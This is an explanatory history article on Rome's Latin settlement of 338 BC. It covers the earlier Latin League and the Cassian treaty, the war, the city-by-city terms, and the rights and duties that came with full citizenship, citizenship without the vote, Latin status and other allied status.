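# Rome's Latin settlement of 338 BC and the rule of allies through separate ties

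## What tied Rome and the Latin cities together before 338 BC?

In 338 BC the Roman Republic ended a three-year war against the neighbouring Latin cities, dissolved the association through which they had acted together, and settled with each of them separately. Historians call the outcome the Latin settlement, and many treat it as the pattern for Rome's later rule over Italy. Most of our knowledge of it comes from Livy's *The History of Rome*, written some three centuries later. Before the war, Romans and Latins spoke the same language, worshipped at the same sanctuaries and married into one another's families, and they had fought on the same side for much of the previous 150 years.

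Latium, the Latins' country, is a small region made up of a plain and a ring of volcanic hills south-east of the lower Tiber, with Rome at its northern edge. Tusculum stood in the Alban Hills some 15 miles from Rome, and Aricia and Lanuvium lay a few miles further on, around the same hills. Tibur (now Tivoli) and Praeneste (now Palestrina), two of the strongest Latin cities, were roughly 20 and 23 miles to the east. Near them was the small town of Pedum, which History of War's *Latin War, 340-338 BC* places just over 15 miles from Rome. Lavinium and Ardea were close to the coast, about 20 miles to the south, and the port of Antium was beyond them, a little over 30 miles from Rome. Antium belonged to the Volsci, who had pushed down from the hills into southern Latium. Until the middle of the fourth century, according to *Treaties, allies and the Roman conquest of Italy* (2009), Roman armies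 never went further than about fifty miles from the city.

### The Latin League

The Latin cities governed themselves, but they met in councils, chose joint leaders in wartime and shared cults. The modern name for this association is the "Latin League", which has no exact equivalent in Latin. Stephen Oakley, who wrote a detailed commentary on Livy, thinks it beyond reasonable doubt that before 338 BC the Latins had a political league and that it met at a place called Ferentina, probably near Aricia and Lake Nemi. Key to Umbria's *Rome and the Latins*, a web history of the period, quotes his argument alongside evidence from Cato, a Roman writer of the second century BC. Cato described how a "Latin dictator" from Tusculum had dedicated a grove to Diana near Aricia. Eight peoples took part: those of Tusculum, Aricia, Lanuvium, Lavinium, Cora, Tibur, Pometia and Ardea.

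Cato's text survives only through a much later grammarian, in several unreliable versions. Timothy Cornell nevertheless argues that Cato almost certainly copied an inscription at the grove, and that the eight names, which do not include Rome, are probably those of the coalition that fought Rome in the 490s. Pometia and Cora had fallen to the Volsci by 495 BC, so the dedication should be older.

The Romans took part in the Latin Festival, a yearly sacrifice to Jupiter on the Alban Mount. Shared worship could also support a claim to leadership. In a story told by Livy, the Roman king Servius Tullius persuaded the Latins to help build a temple of Diana on the Aventine hill in Rome, and by agreeing they conceded that Rome was their leader. Key to Umbria is cautious about both the story and Servius, but notes that Romans of the late Republic knew the story well.

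### The Cassian treaty

A *foedus* was a formal treaty that Rome and another community swore before the gods, so breaking it was a religious offence as well as a diplomatic one. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* notes that the fetials, a college of Roman priests, still took part in solemnising peace treaties in the first century BC. In practice, a Latin town with a *foedus* could not let Volscian raiders through on their way to Rome in the hope that they would spare its own fields.

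The foedus between Rome and the Latins takes its modern name, the Cassian treaty (*foedus Cassianum*), from Spurius Cassius, the consul who concluded it. Consuls were the two magistrates who headed the Roman state for a year at a time. Tradition puts the treaty in 493 BC, a few years after the Romans had beaten the Latins at Lake Regillus, near Tusculum. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus gives its terms in his *Roman Antiquities* (6.95):

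- There was to be peace between the Romans and all the Latin cities for as long as heaven and earth kept their places.
- Neither side was to make war on the other, bring in foreign enemies, or grant a safe passage to anyone attacking the other.
- Each was to help the other with all its forces when an enemy attacked.
- Each was to have an equal share of the booty from wars they fought in common.
- Courts were to settle lawsuits over private contracts within ten days, in the community where the parties had made the contract.
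- Nobody was to add to the treaty or take anything from it without the consent of the Romans and of all the Latins.

Read literally, the last of these meant that Rome could not lawfully improve the terms for Tusculum or worsen them for Tibur without the agreement of the Latins as a body.

Dionysius published his work around 7 BC, nearly five centuries after the treaty. Oakley judges that his text cannot be a literal translation of an archaic Latin document, but sees no reason to think anyone invented most of its content. *Treaties, allies and the Roman conquest of Italy* is a little more reserved, describing the treaty as an alliance on equal terms if Dionysius is accurate.

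The treaty's date is less certain than its wording. Livy knew of a bronze column inscribed with the text, which named Cassius but not his fellow consul. But Cassius was consul three times, and the Romans needed a reliable list of consuls to work out the year from his name. Livy complained that the lists for these decades disagreed so badly that he could not tell which consuls followed which; he found the battle of Lake Regillus under both 499 and 496 BC. The ancient accounts of the motive are no more reliable. Dionysius presents the treaty as a reward to the Latins for staying peaceful while the Roman commoners revolted against the nobility. Oakley points instead to raids by the Volsci and the Aequi, another hill people, which gave both sides a reason to come to terms.

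Historians have also disagreed over whether Rome belonged to the league or stood outside it. The stronger case is that Rome was a treaty partner outside the league. Cato's list does not include Rome, and Dionysius puts the Romans on one side of the oath and all the Latin cities on the other. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, described the arrangement as an equal alliance between the Roman community and the Latin confederacy. In Livy's narrative of the 340s, the Latins decide what to say to Rome in their own council, led by their own two praetors (chief magistrates). The Romans shared a festival with the Latins but had no seat in that council.

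### Marriage and trade

Two private rights tied individual people together across city boundaries. One was *conubium*, the right to contract a lawful marriage with a citizen of another community. If a man of Tusculum married a Roman woman under it, the marriage was as valid as one between two Tusculans, and their children were legitimate heirs. Later writers thought such couples were common, as a Roman tradition about the eve of the battle of Lake Regillus shows. In it, the senate, Rome's council of leading men, let wives from either people choose between staying with their husbands and going home. Sons were to remain with their fathers and daughters were to go with their mothers. According to the story, almost all the Roman wives came back and all but two of the Latin wives stayed in Rome, but these numbers are patriotic embellishment.

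*Commercium* was the right to own property and make contracts enforceable under another community's law. A Roman who bought a field outside Praeneste had secure title to it, and could sue if the seller took his money and kept the land. The ten-day rule in the Cassian treaty was part of *commercium*. In Mommsen's view, Roman courts normally left a case to a single judge, but disputes between Romans and Latins went to a panel with an odd number of members, probably arbiters from both peoples and an umpire. He thought the panel sat where the parties had made the contract. A quick local hearing was more useful than a principle of equality to someone selling oxen at a market twenty miles from home.

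Dionysius's version of the treaty does not mention marriage. Historians infer that the Latin cities had rights of marriage and trade with one another as well as with Rome, largely because Livy says that in 338 BC Rome forbade most of them to intermarry, trade or hold common councils with one another.

### How the partnership became unequal

Rome may have claimed authority over part of Latium before Cassius swore the alliance with the Latins. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, translated an early treaty between Rome and Carthage, the great trading power of North Africa, and dated it to the first year of the Republic, about 509 BC. In it the Carthaginians promised not to harm Ardea, Antium, Circeii, Terracina and the other Latin cities subject to Rome. They also agreed to stay away from the Latin cities that were not subject to Rome and, if they took one, to hand it over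 to Rome undamaged. Oakley finds that these terms suit the late sixth century. Mommsen dated a treaty with much the same promises to 348 BC, and took it as proof that Rome had by then reduced the Latins to dependence. If Polybius's date is right, Rome claimed mastery over a good part of Latium before it ever agreed to an equal alliance, whereas Mommsen's date implies that the alliance was equal at first and gradually became less so.

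Oakley reckons that the alliance stopped the fighting between Rome and the other Latin states for over a century. The Hernici, a people on the eastern side of Latium, joined in 486 BC, and the allies founded colonies together on land they had taken, including Circeii in Volscian territory. History of War says the Latins provided half the strength of most Roman armies, and Livy also says they supplied a force equal to Rome's. He adds that Romans and Latins had served as soldiers and officers in the same companies, with the same weapons, so that when they fought each other many of them recognised the men opposite.

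The balance of power shifted toward Rome in the early fourth century, when it conquered the Etruscan city of Veii, just across the Tiber, and then the Pomptine plain in southern Latium. The Aequi and Volsci were no longer much of a threat, and several Latin cities now had more to fear from Rome. Some fought alongside their old Volscian enemies. In 381 BC Rome absorbed Tusculum. In 358 BC at least some of the Latins renewed the treaty, apparently because Gallic war bands from the north had frightened them. Some modern summaries treat the renewal as the formal beginning of Roman leadership, but no text of it survives to settle the question. Tibur and Praeneste stayed out and made peace only in 354 BC, after a long war. Although Mommsen thought that the Latins still had some remnants of equality, including a formal right to a third of the gains of war, shared with Rome and the Hernici, they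 had lost enough in other ways to be angry.

Rome then began to deal with peoples beyond the Latin cities. In 354 BC it made a treaty with the Samnites, a powerful federation in the Apennine mountains, and in 343 BC it went to war with them over Campania, the rich plain around Capua, south of Latium. According to Livy, the Campanians had surrendered themselves to Rome in return for protection. The war ended in 341 BC with a renewed treaty that left the Samnites free to attack a smaller people, the Sidicini. Rome refused to take the Sidicini under its protection, so they turned to the Latins, and a joint army of Latins, Sidicini and Campanians invaded Samnite territory.

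The Samnites asked the Roman senate to call off its allies. According to Livy, the senators did not want to admit that the Latins no longer obeyed them, and feared that giving an order would lose them altogether. They replied that the Campanians were bound by their surrender and had to keep the peace, but that nothing in the Latin treaty stopped the Latins from fighting whomever they pleased. This answer frightened the Campanians and emboldened the Latins. The Latins held frequent councils, supposedly about the Samnites, where they planned a war against Rome, but some Latins with friends and relatives in the city sent word of the plan.

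The senate summoned ten Latin leaders, and the Latins met beforehand to agree on their reply. Livy gives the main speech to one of their two praetors, Lucius Annius of Setia, a Roman colony. Annius argues that if the treaty is equal and the Latins provide half the army, they should have half the government. In Rome he demands that one of the two consuls and half the senate be Latin, in a single republic, and he offers to let everyone be called Romans. The consul Titus Manlius answers that if the senate accepts such terms, he will come in with a drawn sword and kill every Latin he finds there.

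The story that the Latins demanded a share in Rome's government in 340 BC is probably an invention. History of War considers the demands too close to those of the Italian allies who rebelled in 91 BC, when Roman citizenship had become valuable. In 340 BC Rome was still a local power, and a share in its government was less obviously worth fighting for. Modern historians generally explain the war as the Latins' last attempt to keep their independence before Roman territory surrounded them. If so, those who received Roman citizenship in the settlement would hardly have seen it as what they had wanted all along.

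### The war of 340–338 BC

In 340 BC the consuls Manlius and Publius Decius Mus marched into Campania with Samnite support and beat the Latins and Campanians near Mount Vesuvius. When Decius saw his wing give way, he dedicated himself and the enemy army to the gods of the underworld and rode into the Latin ranks to die. Troops from Lanuvium missed the battle because their city had deliberated too long. Manlius won again at Trifanum, after which the Latins surrendered and Rome gave much of their land to its own commoners. The Latins took up arms again in 339 BC because of the lost land, and a combined force from Tibur, Praeneste and Velitrae, with help from Lanuvium and Antium, held Pedum against one of the new consuls. Livy writes that by 338 BC the Latins were too weak for open war but too bitter for peace, so they agreed to stay behind their walls and send help from all Latium to whichever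 town the Romans attacked. Only the men of Tibur and Praeneste reached Pedum. The consul Gaius Maenius caught the contingents of Aricia, Lanuvium, Velitrae and Antium at the river Astura and routed them, while his colleague Lucius Furius Camillus defeated the Tiburtines and stormed Pedum on the same day. The two consuls then took one city after another across Latium, by assault or surrender, and left garrisons in them.

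### How far to trust Livy

Livy lived from 59 BC to AD 17 and worked from earlier historians, several of whom had lived through the Italian revolt of 91 BC and seem to have read its quarrels back into the fourth century. He or his predecessors composed the speeches, as was normal in ancient histories. He did question his sources. He leaves open whether Annius died in a fall on the temple steps, as some of them claimed, and allows that the thunderstorm in the same scene may be a fiction. Later in his work, he declines to vouch for a story that Capua made the same demand for a consul in 216 BC, because it looked too much like the Latin one. His dates are conventional and probably about four years too early for this war. His outline of events is more reliable than his account of motives and speeches, and most reliable where later Romans could check it against other evidence. For example, he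 mentions a bronze tablet in the temple of Castor recording a grant of citizenship to the Campanian nobility, and a treaty with the people of Lavinium that the Romans had renewed every year since the war, ten days after the Latin Festival.

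## What did Rome decide for each city?

With Latium under garrison, the consul Camillus asked the senate to decide its future quickly, because so many peoples were waiting between hope and fear. Livy reports in his history, *Ab urbe condita*, that the leading senators liked the way Camillus had put the question but wanted to judge each case on its merits, because the cities' circumstances differed. They asked him to present the cities to them by name.

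Monica Chiabà, in a chapter of Cifarelli, Gatti and Palombi's *Oltre “Roma medio repubblicana”* (2019), points out that each city resisted or surrendered on its own after the battles of 338 BC, so the consuls were already dealing with the cities one by one. In her view, the league had in practice ceased to exist before the senate met.

The settlement also had a precedent from two years earlier. Livy writes that after the victory at Trifanum in 340 BC, the consul Manlius rewarded or punished each community as it deserved. As punishment, the Latins, the Volscian town of Privernum and Capua lost land, which Roman commoners received in small plots. Capua lost the Falernian plain, north of the river Volturnus. According to Livy, a settler received either two iugera in Latium plus three-quarters of a iugerum near Privernum, or three iugera in the Falernian plain, where the extra quarter compensated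 for the distance. A iugerum was about a quarter of a hectare, so either way a family got roughly 0.7 hectares. The Latin is awkward, and Key to Umbria's *Political Settlements in 340 BC* follows another reading, in which settlers at Privernum received the whole two and three-quarter iugera there.

Livy does not say which Latin cities lost this land. Chiabà suspects Setia and Circeii, because plots that combined Latin and Privernate fields had to lie close to Privernum, and because the two praetors who led the Latins into the war came from those towns.

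The people of Lavinium and the aristocrats of Capua escaped the confiscations of 340 BC because, in Livy's account, they had not revolted. Rome gave citizenship to the Capuan aristocrats, who were 1,600 horsemen, and the rest of the Capuans had to pay each of them 450 denarii a year. Rome did not strike the denarius until late in the third century BC, so a later writer must have supplied the figure. If the arrangement itself is authentic, Capua's commoners owed their aristocrats an annual payment in addition to losing land to Roman settlers.

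In the decisions Livy reports for both years, "full citizenship" included the right to vote and to stand for office at Rome. "Citizenship without the vote" brought a Roman's duties and private rights, but not these two political rights.

| Community | Conduct in the war | Status received | Land or other penalty | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanuvium | Helped Pedum in 339 BC; fought at the Astura in 338 BC | Full citizenship | Had to share its temple of Juno Sospita with Rome | Few |
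| Aricia | Fought at the Astura | Full citizenship | None recorded | May also have had a treaty with Rome |
| Nomentum | Not recorded | Full citizenship | None recorded | No source explains why it is on the list |
| Pedum | Centre of resistance in 339 BC; fell by storm in 338 BC | Full citizenship | None recorded | Its voting district |
| Tusculum | Fought on the Latin side | Kept the citizenship it had held since 381 BC | A few ringleaders took the blame | What happened to the ringleaders |
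| Velitrae | Fought at Pedum and the Astura, after many earlier revolts | Probably citizenship | Walls demolished, senators exiled, their land given to colonists | Whether its people had the vote |
| Antium | Helped Pedum; on Chiabà's reading, Maenius routed its allies at the Astura before they could join its troops | Citizenship, and a colony of Roman citizens | Lost its warships and access to the sea | Whether people outside the colony had the vote |
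| Tibur and Praeneste | Fought at Pedum in 339 and 338 BC | Independent allies | Lost land | How much land; under which treaty |
| Lavinium | No revolt, according to Livy | Treaty with Rome renewed | None | Whether Rome absorbed it in 338 BC |
| The remaining Latins | Setia and Circeii led the revolt; others varied | Separate communities tied to Rome | Lost intermarriage, trade and common councils with one another | Livy names none of them |
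| Capua | Joined the Latins; surrendered in 340 BC | Citizenship without the vote | Lost the Falernian plain; had to pay its horsemen | Date: 338 or 334 BC |
| Capua's 1,600 horsemen | Did not join the revolt | Roman citizenship in 340 BC | None; received the annual payment | Whether they had the vote (Oakley: almost certainly) |
| Cumae and Suessula | Not recorded | Citizenship without the vote | None recorded | Date; Oakley thinks they had probably sided with Capua |
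| Fundi and Formiae | Let Roman armies pass | Citizenship without the vote | None recorded | Date: 338 or 329 BC |

For Lanuvium and the three towns that received the same terms, Livy writes only "citizenship". Historians take this to mean full citizenship because a few lines later he adds "without the vote" for Capua and the coastal towns. He is less careful about listing the cities. He includes Setia and Circeii, which had supplied the leaders of the revolt, in "the rest of the Latin cities" without naming them. Chiabà thinks this phrase refers mainly to the seven surviving colonies that Rome and the Latins had founded before the war: Signia, Norba, Ardea, Circeii and Setia in Latium, and Sutrium and Nepet to the north. Livy leaves out Cora, an old Latin town that seems to have stayed out of the war and probably remained independent under its own treaty.

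Lavinium is hard to classify. Versions of Livy differ over whether the troops who set out too late for the battle near Vesuvius came from Lanuvium or Lavinium, and both Chiabà and Key to Umbria read Lavinium. The head of the column had just passed the gates when news of the defeat arrived, and the troops turned back. The city's praetor, Milionius, reportedly said that they would pay the Romans a high price for so short a march. In Key to Umbria's view, Lavinium went unpunished and kept both its land and its nominal independence, partly because the Romans traced their own origins to that stretch of coast, where Aeneas had landed in legend. Chiabà suspects that Rome punished the city by absorbing it into the Roman state in 338 BC, though she lists about as many scholars against that view as for it. The yearly renewal of Lavinium's treaty does not decide the matter, because a treaty could outlast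 a city's independence. An inscription from Pompeii names an official responsible for renewing it under the emperor Claudius, in the first century AD, when the people of Lavinium had long been Roman citizens.

### Lanuvium, Velitrae and Tibur

Lanuvium and Velitrae were neighbours on the southern side of the Alban Hills. Both had helped Pedum and fought at the Astura, yet the senate treated them very differently.

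Lanuvium became part of the Roman state with full citizenship and got its sacred things back. A people that surrendered to Rome handed over its shrines along with its walls and fields, which is presumably why the senate had rites to return. The senate did so on condition that the temple and grove of Juno Sospita ("Juno the Saviour"), the city's chief goddess, would belong jointly to the Roman people and the citizens of Lanuvium. The town still ran its own affairs under its traditional magistrates, a local dictator and two aediles, and Chiabà notes the same arrangement at Aricia and Nomentum. Lanuvium could no longer make war or peace for itself. Several of its families later reached the Roman senate.

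At Velitrae the Romans pulled down the walls and deported the whole local senate across the Tiber. According to Livy, anyone who caught one of these men on the near side of the river could hold him in chains until the captive paid a fine of 1,000 asses, the Roman bronze coin. So many Roman colonists took over the senators' land that the town looked as populous as before. Ordinary Veliternians seem to have stayed where they were. Rome applied the same rule to the senators of Privernum in 329 BC.

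Livy says Velitrae was punished severely because it had revolted so many times and because its people were "Roman citizens from old times", which would make them traitors as well as enemies. He was probably wrong about the citizenship. In Chiabà's reconstruction, Velitrae was a joint colony of Rome and the Latins, settled in 494 BC and reinforced two years later, and Volscian newcomers soon came to dominate it. Timothy Cornell suggests that Livy assumed early colonists were Roman citizens because colonists in his own day were.

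It is also unclear whether the Veliternians could vote after 338 BC, because Livy does not say what status they received. Most scholars think they had citizenship without the vote. The best evidence for this is a short bronze inscription of the third century BC, found at Velitrae. It is not in Latin and mentions two magistrates with the Italic title *meddix*. Heikki Solin asks why a town of full citizens would still write official documents in Volscian two or three generations later. Oakley replies that people so close to Lanuvium must have spoken Latin as well, and that the context in Livy points to full citizenship. Key to Umbria supports Oakley's view on the basis of distance. Between 389 and 329 BC, every other town that Rome absorbed with the vote was within about 60 kilometres of the city, and those it absorbed without the vote were at least 90 kilometres away. Velitrae is about 40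 kilometres from Rome. Michael Crawford has since questioned whether the inscription belongs to Velitrae, and if it does not, the majority view loses its main evidence.

Rome founded a colony of its own citizens at Antium and let the Antiates enrol if they wished, but it confiscated their warships and barred them from the sea. The Romans took some of the ships to their docks and burnt the others. They fixed the bronze beaks of the burnt ships, *rostra* in Latin, to the speakers' platform in the Forum, which gave the platform its name and English the word "rostrum". There is similar doubt about whether the Antiates could vote. Livy says that they received citizenship and does not add "without the vote". Because Antium was by then a Volscian town, many modern historians infer that they did not get the vote. Cornell objects that modern scholars, not the Romans, sorted these communities by race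 and language. In 317 BC the Antiates complained to the senate that they were still living without fixed laws or magistrates, and the senate told the colony's patrons to draw some up.

Tibur had fought longer and harder than most, and its army was the strongest in the field at Pedum. It kept its independence but lost land. According to Livy, Rome took land from Tibur and Praeneste because they had once joined forces with the Gauls out of resentment at Roman power, not because of the recent rebellion, in which Tibur had only done what the other Latins did. Tibur had allied with the Gauls in 361 BC, when a Gallic army camped three miles from Rome, and had made peace in 354 BC. An offence that old looks like a pretext, and Key to Umbria regards it as one.

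Rome probably left Tibur independent for practical reasons. Edward Salmon, a historian of Roman colonisation, argued that Tibur and Praeneste were old, populous cities that would have hated annexation and stayed on the edge of revolt, so it was wiser to make them allies. The senate could do this safely because it had made Pedum and Nomentum Roman. Pedum lay between the two cities and cut them off from each other, while Nomentum was north-west of Tibur. The land Rome confiscated from Tibur and Praeneste probably lay on the sides that mattered for defence. Lily Ross Taylor, who mapped Rome's voting districts, inferred its position from the districts the two cities joined when they finally became Roman. Each joined the district next to the land it had lost, apparently because it was getting that land back.

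Historians do not know whether Tibur's relations with Rome after 338 BC rested on the old Cassian treaty or on a new one, but the city, twenty miles from Rome, was legally independent. Chiabà cites Polybius, in whose day a Roman on trial for his life could go into voluntary exile in Naples, Praeneste or Tibur and be safe there, because those cities had sworn treaties with Rome.

### Did all this happen in 338 BC?

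Livy presents the settlement as one debate, in which the consul reads out the names and the senate decides. Velleius Paterculus gives different dates in his *Compendium of Roman History*, written around AD 30, where he lists the colonies Rome had founded and the citizenship it had extended since the Gauls captured the city. In his list, which Key to Umbria quotes, the Campanians of Capua received citizenship without the vote in the year when Spurius Postumius and Titus Veturius were consuls. Historians write that year as 334/3 BC, because a scholar of the late Republic inserted four fictitious years into the Roman calendar and one of them falls here. Velleius dates the grants to Fundi and Formiae three years after Capua's, and the censors' grant of citizenship to Acerrae, another Campanian town, a year after that.

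His dates for Fundi and Formiae contradict each other. He says they became Roman three years after 334/3 BC, but also one year before the censors he names, who held office in 332. But he is right where Livy allows a check. He says that Rome founded a colony at Cales, near Capua, in the same year as the grant to the Campanians, and in Livy the same two consuls propose that colony, with 2,500 settlers. Livy also puts the grant to Acerrae in the year of the census, 332 BC, although in his version a praetor carried the law.

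Oakley prefers Velleius's date for Capua. He thinks it much more likely that Livy or one of his sources grouped measures from several years together than that Velleius spread one year's decrees over several. He also doubts that the Romans could have made such radical reforms in one year. On his dating, Capua received its final terms six years after it surrendered, and he presumes that the two sides negotiated in the meantime, with Rome very much the stronger party. Key to Umbria adds that Rome may have wanted a firmer hold on the area before settling the terms. The colonists at Cales, only 13 kilometres from Capua, were close enough to keep watch on it.

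Oakley moves the grant for Fundi and Formiae to 329 BC. The year before, Vitruvius Vaccus, a man from Fundi, had led a revolt at Privernum. In the version Livy prefers, the people of Fundi assured the consul that they had taken no part and were grateful for their recent citizenship. Livy also knew an account by the earlier historian Quadrigarius, in which Fundi had fought against Rome. Oakley finds this account more believable and is tempted to conclude that Rome absorbed Fundi, Formiae and Privernum together, after the revolt. This date is less secure than the one for Capua, since it relies on correcting Velleius as well as rejecting Livy.

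"The settlement of 338" is therefore a fair name for what happened to the Latin cities, where Livy's date has no serious rival, but it is misleading for his chapter as a whole. The process took about eleven years. The confiscations began in 340 BC, and Capua probably received its terms in 334 and Fundi perhaps in 329. The single debate in which the senate decided the fate of every community from Lanuvium to Suessula is, at least in part, a literary arrangement. The decisions were still separate, even though they were spread over several years. If Oakley is right, the Capuans agreed to their terms knowing what Lanuvium had received and what had happened to the senators of Velitrae.

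### The census of 332 BC

New citizens could not vote until the censors, the magistrates who registered citizens and their property, had enrolled them in a tribe. The Roman tribes were by this time territorial voting districts, and in the assemblies that voted by tribe, each tribe had one vote, whatever its size. Livy records that in 332 BC the censors Quintus Publilius Philo and Spurius Postumius assessed the new citizens and added two tribes for them, the Maecia and the Scaptia. Rome had 25 tribes in 387 BC and had added two more in 358 BC, so the new tribes brought the total to 29.

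This was the first census since the war, and Oakley thinks it put the decisions of 338 BC into effect. If so, the men of Lanuvium, Aricia, Nomentum and Pedum had been full citizens for about six years before they could vote. The census also re-registered the Romans who had moved to confiscated land.

The censors put some of the new citizens into old tribes rather than new ones. Tusculum was already in the Papiria, and Aricia went into the Horatia, both old districts that could expand. Taylor thought that Nomentum joined the Cornelia and Pedum the Menenia, also old tribes, but Oakley considers the evidence too thin, and a more recent study puts Pedum in the Pupinia. Lanuvium was almost certainly in the Maecia, which was named after a nearby military camp. Latin cities that had been on the same side in the war now voted in at least three different tribes.

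Scholars disagree about where the Scaptia was. Taylor placed it at Velitrae because the emperor Augustus's family was prominent there. His biographer Suetonius says he belonged to two tribes, the Fabia and the Scaptia. The Fabia came from Julius Caesar, who had adopted him, so the Scaptia should have come from his natural father. Solin answers that the family may not have been from Velitrae originally, and that the four surviving inscriptions that seem to name men from the town each give a different tribe, none of them the Scaptia. He prefers an older suggestion, that the district was between Ardea and Aricia. Oakley observes that in either position, the two new tribes joined the Pomptine plain, where Romans had been settling since the 380s, to the rest of Roman territory.

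## What did each status give and demand?

The decisions of 338 BC and the following years left four grades of people under Roman leadership: full citizens, citizens without the vote, Latins, and other allies. Livy seldom explains what each status involved, and none of Rome's treaties with individual Italian allies survives. Most of the detail comes from evidence about the third and second centuries BC, and some of it may not have applied at first.

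### Full citizenship

A landowner in Aricia became a Roman citizen. His town was now a *municipium*, a community that had lost its independence to Rome but still ran its local affairs, so he could still hold office at home. Roman private law governed his marriage, his will and his contracts with other Romans. He could buy land anywhere in Roman territory, vote in his tribe if he travelled to Rome, and stand for office there. In exchange, he served in the legions when the consuls called him up and paid the *tributum*, a property tax that funded the soldiers' pay.

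Historians used to give the soldiers more attention than the tax. In a chapter of Armstrong and Fronda's *Romans at War* (2020), James Tan writes that for years he taught, as he had been taught, that Rome took men rather than money from the Italians it defeated. He now thinks this is wrong for every community that Rome enfranchised, because each new citizen with enough property to serve was also a new taxpayer. In his account, the tax and military pay both began around 406 BC, long before Rome struck coins. Men called *tribuni aerarii* collected the tax in weighed bronze, or in whatever else the two parties would accept, and paid the soldiers themselves, so for most soldiers in most years the money did not pass through the treasury.

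The Romans found the tax hard to bear. In 378 BC they refused to fight until they were promised that nobody would have to pay it or face a court for debt that year. They remembered 347 BC, a year without a war, as a good one mainly because they had no tax to pay. After the settlement, new citizens such as the Aricians helped pay for the army that had defeated them. Tan develops a suggestion by Nathan Rosenstein that Rome wanted new citizens partly to spread this cost among more people. Livy gives no such motive, so it remains an inference.

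### Citizenship without the vote

In Livy's account, the people of Capua received the private rights of Roman citizens. A Capuan landowner could therefore marry a Roman, own Roman land and make contracts that Roman courts would enforce, but he could not vote or hold office at Rome. He owed Rome military service, perhaps in separate Campanian units. His taxes are less clear. Tan thinks communities like Capua probably made large payments to the treasury, while other Romans dealt individually with the collectors.

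Towns with this status kept different amounts of freedom. The military historian Bret Devereaux notes in his blog, *Collections*, that the Campanians kept a good deal of self-government and that ancient writers continued to call them allies. Satricum and Anagnia, two towns south-east of Rome that received the same status later in the century, lost most or all of theirs. How far Roman law displaced local custom inside Capua is uncertain.

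These differences are a reason to doubt that the Romans had one well-defined status in mind. Henrik Mouritsen, in *The Civitas sine suffragio: Ancient Concepts and Modern Ideology* (2007), challenges the usual picture of a uniform half-citizenship and thinks modern ideas have done much to shape it. If he is right, "citizenship without the vote" is a convenient label for several arrangements, and it is risky to infer what the people of Fundi could do from what the Capuans could.

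### Latin status

Tibur remained a separate state with its own magistrates, courts and taxes. Its people were not Roman citizens and paid no *tributum*. According to Oakley's commentary, as quoted by Key to Umbria, the treaties tied cities like Tibur so closely to Rome that they could not have an independent foreign policy, and they had to send troops to fight beside the Romans. In return, their people had privileges that other allies lacked. Oakley lists *commercium*, *conubium* and a right to become Roman citizens by moving permanently to Roman territory. Few historians question the first two, but many reject the third.

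Latins had at most a token vote. Later, those who were in Rome on the day of an assembly could vote, but only together in a single tribe. Rome had 35 tribes by then, so Latins could sway only one vote in 35, however many took part.

Rome also gave this status to its Latin colonies, self-governing towns that it founded on conquered land, often far from Latium. A Roman who joined one gave up his citizenship and became a Latin. "Latin" gradually came to mean a legal status rather than a connection with Latium. For example, a man in an Apulian colony could be a Latin even if his grandfather had been a Roman citizen, while the descendants of the Latins of Aricia were Romans.

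### The other allies

Most communities further away had only an alliance with Rome. They kept their own laws and governments, and Rome very rarely stationed officials or garrisons among them. An allied landowner had no general right to marry a Roman or to own Roman land under Roman law, but he could rent some of the public land that Rome had confiscated.

Rome asked these allies for soldiers but, unusually for an ancient empire, not for tribute. They still bore a heavy cost, because each community equipped and paid its own contingent and appointed an officer and a paymaster to go with it. The Latins served on the same terms. Rome supplied only the rations, which allied soldiers received free. Devereaux doubts this was generosity, because a Roman paymaster who wanted to charge for the grain would have had to settle accounts with a dozen allied paymasters.

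Allied soldiers normally received the same share of the plunder as Romans. In 177 BC the consul Gaius Claudius gave them half as much as the Romans, and they marched in his triumph in silence instead of singing the usual rude songs about their general. Timothy Cornell compared the system to a gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them and promising them a share of the next robbery. Rome was also bound to defend its allies from outsiders and from one another.

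### Four landowners

Suppose four men of similar wealth each want to marry a Roman, buy a Roman farm, vote at Rome and stay out of the army. One lives in Aricia, one in Capua, one in Tibur and one in Arpi, an Apulian city that became a Roman ally later in the fourth century.

| | Aricia: full citizen | Capua: citizen without the vote | Tibur: Latin | Arpi: other ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marry a Roman | Yes | Yes | Yes, through *conubium* | Only with a special grant |
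| Buy a Roman farm | Yes | Yes | Yes, through *commercium* | Not with secure title; could rent public land |
| Vote at Rome | Yes, once the censors had enrolled him | No | No, apart from the later token vote | No |
| Resist a levy | Together with other citizens at Rome | No vote for the consuls who called him up | Only through his own city | Only through his own city |

The man from Aricia had the best chance of resisting. In 378 BC, before Aricia became Roman, Roman citizens had shown how much they could win by refusing together to fight. A few citizen communities later had written exemptions. In 207 BC, with Hannibal still in Italy, seven coastal colonies of Roman citizens read theirs out to the senate. Key to Umbria quotes Livy's report that the senate accepted only those of Antium and Ostia, and made the younger men of both towns swear not to sleep outside the walls for more than thirty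 nights while the enemy was in Italy.

The consuls told each allied city, such as Tibur or Arpi, how many soldiers to send, and left its magistrates to choose the men. A man with a good excuse had to make it at home, to neighbours who would have to replace him if they let him off. If the whole city thought the demand too high, it could send envoys to the Roman senate. It could also refuse outright, as twelve Latin colonies did in 209 BC, but this broke its obligations to a much stronger power.

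### Could a Latin become Roman by moving to Rome?

Many modern handbooks state that Latins had a *ius migrandi*, a right to settle in Rome and become citizens there. Gagliardi (2020), in *La romanistica ottocentesca e la costruzione niebuhriana del ius migrandi*, traces the idea to the German historian Barthold Georg Niebuhr, who proposed it in 1811 and developed it in 1830. Theodor Mommsen then gave it much wider authority. In *The History of Rome*, he listed unlimited freedom to migrate among the private rights that the league's treaties guaranteed, and he thought Rome ended it after becoming the sole power in Italy.

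Scholars have never agreed on whether Latins had a right to change their home. Gagliardi lists Michel Humbert and David Kremer among the many who accept the right, and Karl Julius Beloch, Arnold Toynbee, William Broadhead, Altay Coşkun and Elena Isayev among those who deny that it existed in early times. Andreas Alföldi instead argued that Latins could move because they all shared a kind of federal citizenship. If so, the right would presumably have lapsed when Rome dissolved the league.

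The main evidence dates from long after the settlement. In 177 BC envoys from the allies complained to the senate that their people were moving away while the number of soldiers they owed stayed the same. Livy mentions a law that let Latins become Roman citizens if they left a son behind at home. Some allies also used a legal fiction. A Roman's freed slaves became citizens, so a free man would pass for a Roman's slave so that the Roman could free him. The senate agreed to stop the migration and the trick. Devereaux finds the trick surprisingly early and wonders whether Livy borrowed it from disputes some fifty years later, but allows that Livy may have had a record of the senate's decree.

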